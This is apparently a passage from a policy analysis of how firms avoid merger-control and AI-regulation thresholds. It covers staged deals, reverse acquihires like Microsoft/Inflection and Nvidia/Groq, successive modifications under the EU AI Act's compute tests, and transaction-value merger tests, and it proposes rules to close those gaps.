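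American officials acted sooner when they saw a similar structure in November 2025. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, was proposing to pay $6 billion for convertible shares in Metsera, a developer of weight-loss drugs, before filing for merger review. According to HSF Kramer, the FTC wrote to both companies' lawyers, warning that firms can't escape review by dividing an acquisition and filing at the end. Pfizer, which already had clearance for its own bid, bought Metsera instead.

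HSF Kramer consider a staged purchase lawful if the buyer takes a first block of shares below the threshold, files for clearance, and pays for the rest only after receiving it. If the authority objects, the buyer keeps a small stake and the existing shareholders keep the rest. A legislature that wants a simple rule against staging could therefore forbid buyers to pay for any shares above the threshold before clearance.

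### Vanderlande and Siemens Logistics

Firms can also change a deal after an authority has begun to review it. In October 2024 Vanderlande announced that it would buy Siemens Logistics, a competitor in airport baggage handling, for €300 million. The deal was below the EU thresholds but had to be notified in Germany, where the companies filed late that year. The German authority objected. The law firm Weil (2026) reports that the companies then restructured the deal so that they no longer had to file in Germany, and completed the part outside the United States in May 2025. They completed the American part in February 2026.

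In March 2026, ten months after the main closing, the companies notified the deal in Portugal and Spain. Both countries have thresholds based on market share as well as turnover. A market-share threshold depends on how one defines the market, so it is easier to dispute whether a deal is reportable. For example, airport baggage systems could be their own market or part of a larger market for sorting equipment.

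In April the Portuguese authority asked the European Commission to take over the case under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, and the Spanish and Italian authorities joined the request. Beumer, a German competitor, had been lobbying for the referral. The Commission refused in June because the companies had completed the deal more than a year earlier. The Portuguese and Spanish reviews continued.

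Whether § 801.90 or a similar clause would have caught the German redesign depends on what the companies changed. If they permanently left the German business out of the sale, the deal really became smaller and the German authority had less reason to review it. If they placed that business with a friendly third party to collect it later, the redesign would resemble MS Holding. Weil gives no details of the new structure, so the case shows that the companies avoided a filing but not that the redesign was a sham.

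To deal with redesign, a rule could require that once an authority has opened a review, the parties notify any revised version of the deal that they agree within two years, even if it falls below the threshold. The authority could clear a harmless version quickly. This matters because parties often remove part of a deal to meet an authority's concerns, and prohibiting this would be self-defeating. The notification would only let the authority check that they have really removed that part.

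### Facebook Marketplace

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts special duties on "gatekeepers", very large online platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Bion (2026) explains in *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace* that a platform counts as an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. These figures create a presumption, much as 10^25 FLOP does under the AI Act.

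On 31 July 2023 Meta limited the number of listings that each user could publish on Facebook Marketplace, its service for buying and selling goods. The Commission had been identifying business users by a criterion based on listings, which no longer worked after the change. On 5 September the Commission designated Meta as a gatekeeper for several services, including Marketplace. It relied on data from the previous three years and did not consider the July change.

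On 3 June 2026, the General Court of the European Union annulled the part of the Commission's decision about Marketplace (*The General Court annuls the decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper*, 2026). The court held that a designation has to reflect the facts on the day the Commission makes it, so the Commission was wrong to rely on past data alone. The court also found the Commission's reasoning inadequate because it hadn't analysed how the new limit affected its conclusion that businesses used Marketplace to sell to consumers. Without such use, Marketplace would not be the kind of service the Commission had designated. Meta remained a gatekeeper for Messenger.

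The court did not find that Meta changed the listings to escape designation. A limit on listings can have ordinary purposes, such as keeping shops off a service meant for private sellers. The court also did not decide that Marketplace was below the thresholds in September 2023.

Article 13 of the DMA, its anti-circumvention rule, forbids a platform company to split up its services, by contract, technical design or any other means, to get around the user and financial thresholds. The Commission can still designate a company that does so as a gatekeeper, and it can demand the information it needs to investigate a suspected split. Other paragraphs forbid existing gatekeepers to undermine their duties, for instance through interface design.

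This article fits a company that divides one marketplace into three apps with 20 million users each, but it doesn't obviously fit one that makes its marketplace less useful to businesses. If businesses do leave, fewer of them depend on the platform and there is less reason to regulate it. The company might reverse the change once the authority stops monitoring it, but the authority could check regularly and quickly designate the company again.

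A legislature that prefers past figures has to write that into the law. California's revenue test is written this way, which prevents last-minute redesign but also causes the one-year lag. An authority that adopts past figures on its own, as the Commission did with Marketplace, may lose in court.

### One model or several

A developer might similarly try to divide one model into several. It could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, release it, train it further with another 2 × 10^24, and call the result a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule this out. They treat everything the provider (the company that puts a model on the market) does from the large pre-training run onwards as work on the same model. The developer therefore has one model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and must notify the Commission.

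Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that in the Commission's earlier draft, a provider's own modification could create a new model. The final version protects better against splitting. It also covers work that others do on the provider's behalf, so a second stage done by a contractor is treated as if the provider had done it.

When an independent firm modifies somebody else's model, the European Commission treats the firm as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a model with systemic risk, a firm that meets this test takes on the full duties for such models, including notification.

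Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it for others to modify. One firm trains it further with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A second, unconnected firm then trains that modified version with another 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is a third of the original model's compute, or 1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the first firm is below it. The second firm is also below the threshold, whether it is calculated from the original model or from the version the firm received, which took 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and would have a threshold of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

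The Commission's guidelines don't add the two modifications together, although their combined compute is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 60 per cent of the original compute. If one firm had made both, it would have become a provider. The Commission set the threshold at a third because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. By that reasoning, the original provider can't foresee the combined effect of these two either, and neither modifying firm has a duty to assess it.

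The gap is easier to reach when the original model is below the threshold for systemic risk. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another firm adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 19 per cent above the threshold. Unless the Commission intervenes, neither firm has to notify it of the modified model, because the developer did not do the extra training and the second firm used slightly less than a third of the original compute.

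The Commission can intervene in both cases. The one-third test is only an indication, so the Commission could decide that a smaller modification had changed a model significantly. It can also designate a model on its own initiative. But it first has to learn that the model exists, and no firm in either example has to report the modification.

The result also depends on what the modifying firms know. If a firm can't find out or estimate how much compute went into a model with systemic risk, the guidelines replace the threshold with a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In the first example, both modifications exceed that. The Commission presumably wanted a cautious default, but it means the two firms would become providers if the original developer kept its compute secret, and would not if it published the figure.

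### A rule that adds the steps together

A rule for successive modifications could read as follows:

> A firm that modifies a general-purpose AI model must add its training compute to the compute that earlier firms used to modify the same model. The firm becomes the provider of its version if the total exceeds a third of the compute behind the last version that had a provider. It also becomes the provider if the compute behind its version, including the original training, exceeds 10^25 FLOP and no earlier version did. Firms under common control or acting together count as one. Every firm that passes on a modified model must state the running total.

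In the first example, the totals would be:

| | Own compute | Provider under the guidelines? | Running total | Provider under the new rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 0.9 × 10^25 | No | 0.9 × 10^25 | No |
| Second firm | 0.9 × 10^25 | No | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

The count then starts again from the second firm's version, which was trained with a total of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Later firms could together use up to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP before one of them became a provider. In the example with the smaller model, the firm that added 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP would become a provider because it took the model's total past 10^25 FLOP.

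The rule works like the American one on shares, which ties the total to the company whose shares the buyer holds. Article 5(2) would be a poor model, because it adds up only deals between the same two parties, and here a different firm carries out each step. A two-year limit would also make little sense, because a modified model still contains the results of all its earlier training, whereas a business acquired three years ago may have changed completely.

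A small firm could push the total over the threshold by accident. If earlier firms had used 0.99 × 10^25 in the first example, a start-up that added 0.02 × 10^25 would take on the full duties for a minor adjustment. The rule could exempt any firm whose own modification used less than, say, 3 per cent of the compute behind the last version with a provider, while still counting that compute towards the total. At least twelve exempt firms in a row would then have to modify the model before the total passed a third, and the next firm whose modification was too large for the exemption would become the provider.

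The running total is a more serious problem, because a firm that isn't a provider has no duty to publish anything. The Commission can't create such a duty through guidelines, so the legislature would have to amend the Act. Until then, the Commission could extend its existing default and apply the lower threshold to any firm that can't establish how much compute earlier modifications used. Firms would then have a reason to ask for that figure before building on someone else's version.

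Adding the steps together doesn't settle whether a firm is independent. A developer could stop training a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and let a start-up that it finances finish the training. The European Commission suggests looking at who controls the model's weights (its parameters). The Canon case is a reason to look at the financing too. If the developer pays for the computing time, bears the loss if training fails and has the right to take the finished model back at a fixed price, the start-up is probably acting on the developer's behalf, in which case all the compute counts towards one model.

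A general clause like § 801.90 would help with arrangements that drafters did not foresee, but only as a backstop. The American agencies have brought very few cases under § 801.90 in almost fifty years, and they need evidence of purpose that firms seldom volunteer. In California, developers below the compute threshold file nothing, so the most useful provision to borrow is probably the DMA's power to demand information on suspicion.

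## Deals that move a team and a model without buying the company

Canon ended up owning the company it had paid for. Since 2024, several large technology firms have instead paid for a start-up's technology and staff while its existing shareholders kept the company.

In a licence-and-hire deal, the large firm buys a licence to the start-up's models, code and patents. The founders and many of the engineers resign and join the large firm, and the start-up may agree not to sue over their departure. The start-up can pass the licence fee to its investors as a dividend or by buying back their shares, so the investors may do about as well as they would from a sale. The start-up then carries on with a new chief executive, some cash and few of the people who built its product. American officials call these deals "acquihires" or "reverse acquihires".

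The HSR Act covers purchases of voting shares, of assets, and of controlling interests in partnerships and similar firms. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) contrasts these with deals that consist of job offers and a non-exclusive licence. A company doesn't own its employees, so hiring them isn't normally a purchase of its assets. An exclusive licence usually does count as an asset, because the seller gives up the technology. A start-up that grants a non-exclusive licence can still use its technology and license it to others. If no part of the deal counts as shares or assets, a firm could pay $10 billion, about 75 times the 2026 threshold, without having to report it.

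### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection, an American AI developer, in March 2022. The company trained its own language models and offered a free chatbot, Pi, which it promoted as emotionally intelligent. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues, and almost the whole team moved.

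Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated Microsoft's deal with Inflection, and its decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), describes a set of linked agreements. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees. It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and for a promise from Inflection and its shareholders not to bring claims over the hiring. It also increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and agreed to lend back some of the engineers temporarily to provide technical support. The published decision leaves out the prices, but MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the deal at $650 million.

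Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright was not an option because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Inflection's chatbot, Pi, or for Pi's users and trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent", but that some indicated additional motives. The published version of the CMA's findings leaves those motives out.

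### Why the CMA called it a merger

Under British law, a merger occurs when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise is the activities of a business, or part of them, so a merger can take place without anyone buying shares. Ordinary recruitment and purchases of equipment don't count. The CMA asks whether the buyer got more than it could have by acquiring the same staff and assets separately on the open market, and whether the extra benefit comes from their having been used together before.

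Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "factors of production". The employees had resigned individually, and no job offer depended on how many others accepted. Microsoft said it needed the licence only so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Inflection still owned Pi and could license its technology to anyone.

The CMA gave more weight to the result than to the separate contracts. Microsoft had gained a team that had established projects, shared know-how and its own ways of working, and could continue Inflection's consumer work immediately. Microsoft could not have gained this by hiring the same number of engineers from different companies. The CMA also noted that Microsoft made its job offers only after Inflection had agreed to waive its claims, which makes the moves look less like individual decisions.

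According to the CMA, the team and its know-how would have been enough even without the licence, because AI models soon go out of date unless skilled people keep developing them. This definition is so broad that a firm could fall under British merger control by recruiting a competitor's entire research group, without acquiring anything else. The CMA sets no minimum number of employees, so firms can't easily tell in advance whether the law applies.

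The deal also had to meet a size test. Inflection's UK revenue was too low for the turnover test, so the CMA used the alternative, under which the merged firms must supply at least 25 per cent of some product or service in the UK and the merger must increase their share. The CMA counted visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and estimated a combined share of 60–70 per cent, of which Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points. It included ChatGPT in Microsoft's share because it considered that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. ChatGPT was by far the most popular chatbot, so the deal may well have failed the test without it.

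On 4 September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal. Pi had very few British users and had failed to attract many more, and competitors didn't regard its emotional intelligence as a serious threat.

The CMA does not treat every AI partnership as a merger. The law firm Weil reports that the CMA examined Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, a French developer, and accepted that Microsoft had no "material influence" over the company. Material influence is the lowest level of control that British merger law recognises.

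### The same deal in Brussels and Bonn

Seven EU member states had asked the European Commission to review the Inflection deal. On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Illumina case that a member state can't refer a deal it has no power to review itself. All seven withdrew their requests, as the European Commission (2024) announced on 18 September, a day before its deadline for deciding on them.

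In a statement that Legal Era quotes, the Commission still called the agreements "a structural change in the market" that amounted to a concentration, the EU's legal term for a merger, partly because what remained of Inflection would shift to building AI for businesses. The law firm Noerr explains that the deal had not reached the EU's turnover thresholds, so the Commission had no power to review it without a referral.

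Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, concluded in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) that the hiring and the licence together were in effect a takeover of Inflection. The deal was worth more than €400 million, enough for a German threshold based on transaction value. But that threshold also requires the target to have substantial operations in Germany, and Pi had too few German users. The authority closed the case in November 2024. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*, the authority had until recently not thought that merger control could cover such hiring at all.

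All three authorities thought the deal was a merger, but only the CMA could review it. It met the EU and German definitions of a merger but not their size tests. In the United States, the larger deals that followed were far above the notification threshold, but it is unclear whether they fit the definition of a merger. A legislature that fixes only the definition or only the size test will still miss some of these deals.

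### Five more deals

The values in the table come from press reports, except Groq's. No merger filing for any of the five deals has become public, but HSR filings are confidential, so the firms may still have filed.

| Deal | Date | Value | Structure | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | About $330 million | Licence; Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team | Informal FTC inquiry reported in 2024; no announced outcome |
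| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Non-exclusive licence; Google hired both founders and some researchers | Justice Department inquiry reported in 2025; no announced outcome |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | About $14.3 billion | 49 per cent stake without votes; Meta hired the chief executive | None announced |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive licence; Google hired the chief executive and some researchers | None announced |
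| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | About $17 billion | Non-exclusive licence; Nvidia hired the founder, the president and other staff | Justice Department inquiry, open in September 2026 |

Meta's deal is different because Meta did buy shares. But the HSR Act covers only voting shares, so a large non-voting stake can escape notification whatever it costs. A press release from Senator Warren's office (2026) groups Meta's deal with the licensing deals as transactions that stop just short of a formal acquisition.

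Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, announced that it would remain an independent company under a new chief executive and that its cloud service would continue without interruption. DealStreetAsia's *Nvidia seals tech licensing deal with AI startup Groq, hires key execs* mentions a CNBC report that Nvidia had agreed to buy Groq for $20 billion.

Nvidia's own accounts give a lower figure. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year. Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of this as technology and $14.4 billion, about 85 per cent of the total, as goodwill. Goodwill is the part of a price that the buyer can't assign to any separate asset, and it includes the value of a team that already works together.

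American accounting rules allow a company to record goodwill only when it acquires a business, so Nvidia's accountants must have treated the deal as the acquisition of a business. The HSR Act uses a different definition, so the goodwill Nvidia recorded doesn't prove that it should have filed. But it does count against Nvidia's claim that it only took a licence and hired some people.

### Why firms choose this structure

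The FTC's top antitrust official thinks reverse acquihires appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). This is an enforcer's opinion, and proving it in a particular case would take internal documents. Nvidia at least had a reason to worry about merger review, because it gave up its purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the FTC sued to block it.

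Firms may also want to move quickly. OpenAI had planned to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, for about $3 billion, but the plan collapsed in July 2025. Google's deal became public the same day. If Google had tried to buy Windsurf outright, it would have had to wait at least 30 days for clearance while other firms tried to recruit the same engineers.

A licence-and-hire deal saves time in large part by avoiding merger review. A firm that says it chose the structure for speed could therefore be admitting that it meant to avoid review, a purpose that § 801.90, the American anti-avoidance clause, forbids. The agencies would still have to show that the deal was in substance an acquisition.

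Tax seems a weaker explanation. The licence fee is normally taxable income for the start-up, and its investors may owe tax again when they receive the money. In a sale of shares, usually only the shareholders pay tax. But the buyer can deduct the cost of a licence over several years, which it can't do with the cost of shares, so which structure results in less tax overall varies from deal to deal. There appears to be no public evidence that tax determined the structure of any of these deals.

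The best-supported explanation is that the buyer wanted the staff, not the company. The CMA found some evidence of this in Microsoft's documents, and Nvidia's large goodwill figure is consistent with it. Buyers also avoid taking on unwanted products, leases and lawsuits. But the deals can still do harm. In a speech cited by WilmerHale, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador warned of "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor", in which firms may hire talented people to keep them away from competitors.

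Comparing large deals with small ones would help to separate these motives, because avoiding a filing can't be the reason for a licence-and-hire deal below the notification threshold. Avoidance becomes the likelier explanation if the structure is common only above the threshold, while speed of review probably matters little if it is equally common below it. Researchers would have to compare similar start-ups, since expensive ones may also employ the people buyers most want.

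### What the American agencies have done

In January 2026 FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was starting to examine whether these deals were meant to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). The law firm Mintz (2026) notes that he also asked when such a deal amounts to an acquisition of assets or stock, as it must for the HSR Act to apply. He rejected a single rule for all of them.

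In March the FTC and the Department of Justice asked the public how they should change the merger filing rules, including whether the current rules adequately cover licences and acquihires. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) describes a rise in unreported deals that leave the start-up "intact but not competitively viable". According to the law firm Haynes Boone, state attorneys general replied that firms should have to disclose more about acquihires when they file. That would help the agencies notice a pattern, but it wouldn't apply to firms that don't file.

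According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the FTC was aiming to propose new rules by the end of 2026. The public then normally has at least 60 days to comment, so any new rules are unlikely to apply to firms until well into 2027.

The FTC has extended the definition of an asset before. In 2013 it required drug companies to report licences that transfer all commercially significant rights to a patent, even if the seller keeps the right to manufacture the drug. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2015. A non-exclusive AI licence wouldn't meet that test, because the start-up can sell the same rights to others. A rule for AI would have to cover the licence and the hiring together, and the FTC would have to persuade a court that the combination is an asset.

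The agencies can also challenge a deal that firms didn't have to report. *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'* (Koenig, 2026) reports a senior FTC official's argument that these deals clearly involve the acquisition of assets under antitrust law. If a court agreed, the agencies could sue over a harmful deal without first settling whether the firms should have reported it.

The most important American case so far is Nvidia's deal with Groq. In *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that the Justice Department opened its inquiry soon after the deal was announced and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Reuters, in *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), attributes the story to the New York Times, which cited two people familiar with the matter. Nvidia responded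 that the deal promoted innovation and benefited consumers. Stanciuc points out that this defends the result but doesn't explain why Nvidia chose the structure.

Stanciuc expects the Department to struggle to prove its case, because a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control of a company. The Department could seek fines but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. The maximum fine for failing to file is about $53,000 a day, or about $19 million for a full year. That is roughly 0.1 per cent of what Nvidia agreed to pay, so the fine alone would not deter a similar deal.

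### Who is responsible for the model

AI laws put most of their duties on the company that trained a model or first released it. After a licence-and-hire deal, that company may have hardly any engineers left. The laws' definitions could allow a firm to use such a deal to escape an AI law, but there is no public evidence that any firm has done so. Four of the five deals in the table came before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the fifth was mainly about chips.

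California's SB 53 applies to a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". Suppose a start-up trains a frontier model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and a firm that has never trained one then licenses the weights and hires the team. The start-up remains a frontier developer, but the licensee can apparently offer the same model to its customers without publishing a transparency report, because it didn't train the model.

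If the buyer fine-tunes the model first, the answer is less clear. The compute total for the modified model includes the original training run, so it still counts as a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person itself has used or intends to use, and the buyer used only a little. Firms such as Google and Meta would find it harder to rely on this gap if they had already trained frontier models. The transparency duty applies whenever a frontier developer deploys a new frontier model, and the text doesn't expressly require the developer to have trained it.

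If the buyer pays the start-up $2 billion for the licence, the fee would probably count towards the revenue test and make the start-up a *large* frontier developer the following January. The start-up would then have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, although most of the people able to write one would have just left. With little new revenue, it would return to the lighter duties a year later. The buyer wouldn't share the start-up's duties unless the two companies were affiliates, and a non-exclusive licence is unlikely to make them so.

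The EU's AI Act puts the duties on the provider. The provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing on the market means supplying the model in the EU for the first time. If the start-up has already released the model there, it stays the provider when its staff leave. A buyer that offers the unchanged model isn't the first to supply it.

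Under the Commission's one-third test, a buyer could use another 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model trained with 3 × 10^25 and normally not become a provider. The buyer would then have the team, the weights and most of the users, while the start-up would keep the provider's duties for the original model.

If the start-up never released the model in the EU, the buyer may be the first to supply it there, without having developed it or had someone else develop it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that builds a model into its own product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider if the original developer has clearly excluded use there. The guidelines don't specifically cover a buyer that has also hired the developer's team.

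These gaps close once the buyer trains a new model from scratch, because the buyer is then clearly the developer. This will probably often happen quickly, since the CMA found that AI technology soon becomes obsolete. Until then, the start-up may be unable to carry out its duties. Inflection, for example, needed Microsoft to lend back its former engineers for technical support. If a start-up can no longer investigate a serious incident, its duty to report one is of little use.

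The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed part of this problem. It transferred a developer's duties to anyone who received full intellectual property rights to the model, provided that the seller kept none. This covers an outright sale but not a non-exclusive licence, because the start-up keeps its rights.

The CMA's idea of continuity between the old business and the new one would be a better basis for a rule:

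> If a firm obtains the weights of a covered model and hires a substantial part of the team that developed it, the firm has the developer's duties for every version it uses or offers. The original developer keeps its duties for any version it still offers. Both firms must notify the regulator when the team moves.

This would cover Microsoft's deal with Inflection if the model were above the compute threshold. It would not cover a cloud company that hosts other developers' models, because the team doesn't move, or a laboratory that recruits three researchers from a competitor but gets no weights. "Substantial" is vague, but a fixed threshold of 50 per cent of the team would encourage firms to hire 49 per cent. A regulator could judge each case, and a firm that was unsure could ask the regulator before making job offers.

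## Testing by deal value instead of revenue

A buyer can pay billions for a company that falls below a turnover threshold, because a young company can have millions of users, or a promising drug in trials, and still have hardly any sales. A transaction value test is based on what the buyer pays. The price of Microsoft's deal with Inflection was high enough to meet Germany's transaction value test, although Inflection's turnover was far too low for the EU's thresholds.

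### Facebook and WhatsApp

In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp, a messaging service with about 450 million users, for $19 billion. WhatsApp's revenue the year before was only about $10 million, far too little for the deal to meet the thresholds in the EU Merger Regulation.

The European Commission reviewed Facebook's deal anyway, under a different rule. If at least three member states could review a deal under their own laws, the companies can ask the Commission to review it instead, provided that none of those states objects. The deal met the national thresholds in three states, the minimum, so Facebook could ask for one review in place of several. The Commission approved the purchase in October 2014 without conditions.

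Germany wasn't one of the three because its law then required a second company with more than €5 million of German turnover, which WhatsApp didn't have. According to Competition Policy International (2018), the German legislature had the WhatsApp deal in mind when it designed its value test. Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2016) reported that the first draft set the threshold at €350 million. The final law raised it to €400 million.

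### Three value tests

| | Germany | Austria | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | June 2017 | November 2017 | September 2024 |
| Deal value | More than €400 million | More than €200 million | More than 20 billion rupees (about $240 million in 2024) |
| Turnover still required | More than €500 million worldwide for all parties together, and more than €50 million in Germany for one of them | More than €300 million worldwide and €15 million in Austria, for all parties together | None |
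| Target's local activity | Substantial operations in Germany | Active in Austria to a significant extent | At least 10 per cent of its worldwide users (for digital services), turnover or gross merchandise value |

Outside digital services, the target's turnover or merchandise value in India must also exceed 5 billion rupees. In Germany and Austria, the buyer normally has the required turnover, and a high purchase price replaces the turnover otherwise required of the target.

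### When part of the price depends on the future

German law counts toward the deal's value everything of monetary value that the seller receives, as well as debts that the buyer takes on. Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017) explains that this includes conditional bonuses and payments for a promise not to compete. The parties therefore can't get below the €400 million threshold just by relabeling part of the price.

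They do have to put a value on payments that may never fall due. Suppose a buyer pays €350 million at closing and will pay another €100 million in three years if the target's drug wins approval, which both sides consider 60 per cent likely. The expected value of the second payment is 0.6 × €100 million, or €60 million, which brings the total to €410 million. Other ways of counting it give different results:

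| How the later payment counts | Value of the deal | Above €400 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | €350 million | No |
| At its expected value | €410 million | Yes |
| At its expected value, discounted by 5 per cent a year | €402 million | Yes |
| At its expected value, discounted by 10 per cent a year | €395 million | No |
| In full | €450 million | Yes |

Discounting accounts for money due in three years being worth less than money today. Here, any discount rate above about 6.3 per cent takes the deal below the threshold. So does any estimate of the drug's chances below 50 per cent, even without discounting. According to the same 2017 article, the Bundeskartellamt accepts any valuation method that practitioners recognise, including methods that discount future income. A buyer that wants to avoid filing therefore has some room to choose its assumptions.

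The authority protects itself mainly by asking for the calculation. Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2018) describes draft guidance under which the parties value the deal themselves but must disclose their method and show that the result is plausible. In critical cases, the buyer's management might have to sign a declaration. The authority could also compare the stated probability with the one the buyer's board used when approving the price.

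India's regulations are stricter. If the parties can't establish the value with reasonable certainty, they have to treat the deal as above the threshold. A legislature could go further and count every conditional payment in full, but that would be excessive for drug deals, which often have small initial payments and very large later ones. A deal with €50 million at closing and a 5 per cent chance of another €1 billion would count as €1.05 billion, although its expected value is only €100 million. A short notice would be enough for deals whose maximum price exceeds the threshold but whose expected price doesn't.

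The American notification threshold also depends mainly on deal value, and Kepler and colleagues found deals bunching just below it, where earnouts were unusually common. A value test catches deals that a turnover test misses, but it gives the parties more influence over the result, because they agree the price as part of the deal, while last year's turnover is already in the accounts.

### Local activity

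A country can't reasonably review every expensive deal in the world, so all three tests require the target to be active in the country doing the review. This condition has caused more trouble than the valuation rules.

In 2020 Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay about $8 billion for Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer. The price was far above both the German and the Austrian thresholds. But Grail had no sales in Europe and no significant activity in either country, so the companies did not have to notify the deal there. (The European Commission's attempt to review it by another route led to the court ruling that later ended its review of the Inflection deal.)

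Edwards Lifesciences, an American maker of heart valves, ran into the same condition when it tried to buy a smaller competitor, JenaValve. The price was above €400 million, but the German authority ended its review in February 2025 because the deal did not meet the value test's other requirement (Bundeskartellamt, *Merger proceeding JenaValve/Edwards discontinued*, 2025). Austria's Federal Competition Authority feared that the purchase would strengthen Edwards' already strong position, but the country's Cartel Court refused to examine the deal because JenaValve wasn't significantly active in Austria.

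On appeal, the Supreme Cartel Court held in March 2025 that only existing activity counts. According to Binder Grösswang's *Two new merger control landmark decisions of the Austrian Supreme Cartel Court*, a patent, an EU marketing approval or a market-ready product isn't enough by itself. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the purchase in August 2025. Law (2026) reports in *Edwards' JenaValve acquisition nixed as FTC injunction approved by court* that a federal court granted an injunction in January 2026 and Edwards gave up the deal. Neither European country could review a deal that an American court considered harmful enough to halt.

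German courts have since read the condition more broadly, in a case about Meta's purchase of Kustomer, which makes customer service software. Kustomer had fewer than ten German business customers and made less than 1 per cent of its turnover in Germany, according to the legal publisher Chambers. The Bundeskartellamt nevertheless decided that Meta had to notify. A regional court in Düsseldorf disagreed, partly because the German share of Kustomer's business was so small.

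Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) overturned that ruling in *Meta/Kustomer* (2025). Rosenfeld and Steinbarth (2026) explain in *Merger Control 2026* that the court asked whether the target's activity had a connection to Germany that could create competitive risks there. The court took the gap between Kustomer's high price and its low German turnover as a sign that turnover didn't reflect its competitive potential. Clifford Chance's *German Federal Court of Justice Broadens "Substantial Operations in Germany" Test* (2025) adds that processing German users' data can be enough to establish that connection, even when the target does so for customers outside Germany.

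This interpretation fits the purpose of a value test, but it is hard to apply because many online services process some data about Germans. Noerr's *Opposing tendencies regarding German merger control thresholds* (2026) criticizes the considerable legal uncertainty and calls for a more precise definition.

India's figure of 10 per cent is much clearer, and it suits a country with more than a sixth of the world's population. Austria has only about 0.1 per cent of it, so a worldwide service would almost never have a tenth of its users there. A smaller country could count the target's local users instead, but a fixed minimum would still miss a company that hasn't launched there yet.

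The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), a German government bill, would also cover targets that will probably become active in Germany to a significant extent, normally within two years. It cites Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Inflection as ones that the authority couldn't review under the present wording. An American start-up that plans a German launch next spring would be covered, but the theoretical possibility of a launch wouldn't be enough.

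The industry association Bitkom (2026) objects that the new wording creates legal uncertainty. *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle* (Jeglinski, 2026) reports that experts were divided at a parliamentary hearing in October. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

### What the tests have caught

PYMNTS's *The Transaction Value Threshold in Germany* reports only eight filings under the German value test in 2017 and ten in 2018, some of them precautionary. Critics had predicted a large number of irrelevant foreign filings. The German government now estimates that about 30 deals a year are caught only by the value test, or 3 to 4 per cent of all German merger filings.

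Very few of these deals seem to raise concerns. The bill would let firms submit a short notice first, and the authority would have two weeks to demand a full filing. The German government expects the authority to demand one in about two of 32 cases a year. Two pharmaceutical deals from 2025 are probably typical. The law firm SZA reports that neither target had an approved drug, and that the authority found no significant overlap between the companies' research programmes.

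Weil's *Where there's a will, there's a way* found that by late 2024 neither the German nor the Austrian test had caught any perceived killer acquisitions. Weil also repeats the argument, made against an EU value test, that most of the expensive technology deals the European Commission had reviewed in the previous three years raised no concerns, despite the targets' low turnover.

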